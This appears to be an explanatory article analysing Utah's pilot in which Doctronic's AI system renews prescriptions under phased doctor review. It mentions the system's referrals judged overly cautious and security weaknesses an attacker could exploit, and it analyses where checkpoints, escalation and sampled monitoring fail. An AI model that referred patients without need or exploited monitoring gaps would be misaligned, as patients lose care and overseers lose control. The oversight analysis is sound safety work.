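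Liability is less clear than the list of medicines. The agreement preserves all legal remedies for harmed patients, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. But the company's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the state proposed removing the denial and lifting the cap for renewals. The state's slides for its medical board list clearer liability terms among the pilot's improvements. Yet at the end of August, researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine, cited by Nonalgorithmic, still reported terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, notes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that such liability questions remain unsettled, mostly because nobody has brought them to court.

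### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Suppose a man with diabetes wants to renew his metformin, a common medicine for lowering blood sugar. The process costs him $4 and works like this:

1. He creates an account, and an outside service verifies his identity.
2. He uploads a photo of the bottle or an old label. Software reads the medicine and dose, and checks that the name matches his.
3. The system looks him up in Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, his case goes to a doctor.
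4. The system asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent changes in his health and whether the metformin is working.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers him to a doctor.
6. The prescription goes to his pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. During the first phase, a doctor reviews it before it goes out.

The system must refer a patient to a doctor when the case falls outside the guidelines, is too complex, contains conflicting information or suggests that the medicine is causing complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The agreement mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but doesn't state them, so outsiders can't check whether the system follows them.

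In May, the state proposed a rule that is easier to test, for three drugs that prevent blood clots. The system would ask about signs of bleeding, certain other medicines and planned procedures, and would send the patient to a doctor if any answer was "yes". Ordinary code in an orchestrator could enforce this because the rule doesn't depend on a model's judgment of what counts as complex.

### The first 250 cases

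The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Published accounts all give the number 250 but differ on what it counts. The figure in the agreement is 250 patients across the whole pilot, while Nonalgorithmic describes 250 requests in each group of medicines. The agreement lists at least nine classes of medicine, so counting by class would require at least 2,250 reviews before the last class moved to the next phase. For the second phase, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will review a 10% sample, whereas the agreement requires a review of every case.

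Suppose doctors find no serious error in 250 independent cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.19%

This upper 95% limit is about 3/n for n clean cases, unless n is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and here it gives 3/250 = 1.2%.

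At 100,000 renewals, a rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 serious errors, though the true number could also be zero, since 250 clean cases are consistent with both. If the next 1,000 cases are also clean, the upper limit falls to 3/1,250 = 0.24%, or 240 errors. If doctors review only 100 of those 1,000, it falls to 3/350 = 0.86%, or about 860 errors.

Counting by class matters because doctors can review many cases overall and still learn little about a risky drug. If only five of the 250 cases involve blood thinners, finding no errors in those five is compatible with an error rate of up to 45% for those drugs.

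Later cases may also differ from the first 250. Early users may be healthier or more comfortable with technology, and the state acknowledges that it doesn't know how the pilot's users select themselves. A patient who keeps renewing online may also go longer without seeing a doctor. Doctronic reports that many patients return for a second or third prescription, so the cases may not be independent. If the system lacks a fact about a patient's kidneys, that gap could affect all of the patient's renewals.

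The system may also change. After doctors judged some of the system's referrals too cautious, co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The additional approvals would be borderline cases that the old version sent to doctors, so its clean record is weak evidence that the new version would decide them correctly. Doctronic should restart the count after such a change, just as a bank should revalidate its dispute agent.

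### Results by late 2026

Doctors were still reviewing every renewal about seven months after the launch. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors also judged 31% of the clinical referrals overly cautious.

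The 97% figure is inflated because the second doctor saw only renewals that the first had not approved, which gave each renewal two chances to pass. A second doctor who also checked the approved renewals would probably have questioned some of them. Even at 97%, about 3,000 of every 100,000 recommended renewals would satisfy neither doctor, although some of those might only need more information rather than contain a serious error.

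Later data show that the system completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September, according to Nonalgorithmic, which relies on reporting by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, and both doctors disagreed with the system on each. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up more than 2% of that group. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its figures for the state.

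Outside security testers also found weaknesses that a deliberate attacker could exploit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops block controlled substances. This offers less reassurance about a dishonest patient who wants a medicine on the list.

On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a doctor still reviewed every renewal, which will no longer be true once the first phase ends. The state has since removed one drug from the list and formed a working group with the board. In October, the state approved three more health pilots that could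 eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). One of them covers first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

### Checkpoints, escalation and monitoring

The pilot combines three kinds of human control, which fail in different ways:

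| Control | In the pilot | What stops the renewal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Review in phase 1 | The workflow, every time | The doctor misses the error or lacks the facts |
| Escalation | Referral to a doctor | The system's own decision | The system doesn't recognize the problem |
| Monitoring | Review in phases 2 and 3 | Nothing | The patient already has the medicine, or the sample misses the case |

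Researchers wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, suppose a hospital test last month showed that the man's kidneys are failing, which can make metformin unsafe, and he doesn't mention it. Surescripts shows only that he collected his pills, so the system finds no conflict and doesn't refer him.

A checkpoint may not help the patient either, because the doctor reviews the information the system gathered. Monitoring could miss the problem for the same reason, and could come after he has taken the pills for weeks. All three controls need the test result. The state considered requiring access to patients' health records or a free telehealth visit, but recommended only encouraging them, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It did propose requiring recent laboratory results for blood thinners and one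 diuretic, and the same requirement would make sense for metformin.

Monitoring also depends on sample size. If 20 of 100,000 renewals contain a serious error, a 10% sample will include two of them on average, but it has a 12% chance of including none (0.9²⁰). With a 5% sample, that chance is 36%.

Utah officials posted a draft law on November 24 that defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. According to Nonalgorithmic, five things would not count:

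- checking a sample
- reviewing a decision only once the patient has received it
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in, without judging the decision itself
- letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it
- review by a clinician with too many cases, too little time or too little information

By this definition, phases 2 and 3 involve no meaningful review, and the fourth item would rule out much of what the OCC calls a human on the loop. Systems without meaningful review could still operate under a mitigation agreement, but no agreement could waive malpractice liability. A patient could recover the full amount from any company or person who controlled the system.

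### Whether reviewers catch errors

Agreement rates are poor evidence that doctors catch mistakes, because a doctor who approved every recommendation without reading it would agree with the system 100% of the time. In a letter to the medical board's chair, the American College of Physicians similarly argued that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

The danger is approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention as routine requests accumulate. This can happen without AI, and the state's memorandum describes ordinary practices in which a covering clinician works through a queue of renewals with limited individual review.

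Reviewing 100,000 renewals a year at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours, which is full-time work for about two and a half doctors. Reviewing a 10% sample would take 500 hours. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, each review costs $7.50, nearly twice the $4 fee. The doctor would have to finish each review within 96 seconds to keep its cost within the fee. Doctronic therefore has a financial reason to speed up the reviews or end them.

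Legal risk may also push reviewers to agree with the system. In a Brown University study that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Without AI, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI system had flagged the bleed. In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. These studies measured blame rather than missed errors, but they suggest that a doctor who overrules a system takes a legal risk. Asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the system's would reduce its influence, though it would take more time.

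Doctronic could measure doctors' attention directly by planting errors, as Drapeau proposed for drug factories. Suppose doctors catch 35 of 50 planted unsafe renewals, or 70%. If they then find no serious error in 250 real cases, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/(250 × 0.7) = 1.7%, compared with 1.2% if they caught every error.

A bank has the same problem with its dispute agent. About 4,000 disputes a month exceed the $100 limit, and at five minutes each, reviewing them would take 333 hours, the work of two full-time employees. If the bank assigns only one, she has two and a half minutes to compare the receipt, the address and the ledger. The bank would do better to raise the limit for types of dispute with a good record and give her enough time for the rest. Monitoring is also more useful to the bank than to a patient, because write staging can keep a credit pending until someone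 has checked it.

### Missed checkups and missed medicine

Critics object to treating a renewal as paperwork. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the licensing board, often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argues that a renewal can require individual judgment about side effects, overdue tests and new medicines. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate oversight by a doctor put patients at risk.

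Supporters compare the system with the care people can actually get. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal. Pharmacists in Utah may already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The state cites estimates that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed.

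That last figure covers every reason for missing medicine, including cost and side effects, so faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. The state also concedes that long-term records matter more in managing chronic disease than in emergency prescribing. But running out of medicine can also harm patients, and the critics' case is weaker when the patient would otherwise get no renewal.

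Suppose that, without the system, 10% of 100,000 patients would run out of medicine and 1% of those would come to serious harm. The system would then prevent 100 serious harms. It would cause 50 if its rate of equally serious errors were 0.05%, but 240, more than it prevents, if the rate were 0.24%. Even 1,250 cases without such an error would not be enough to distinguish these two rates. The pilot also has to measure how many patients would have gone without medicine, but the state has scheduled most measures of benefit for the later phases, when doctors no longer approve each renewal in advance.
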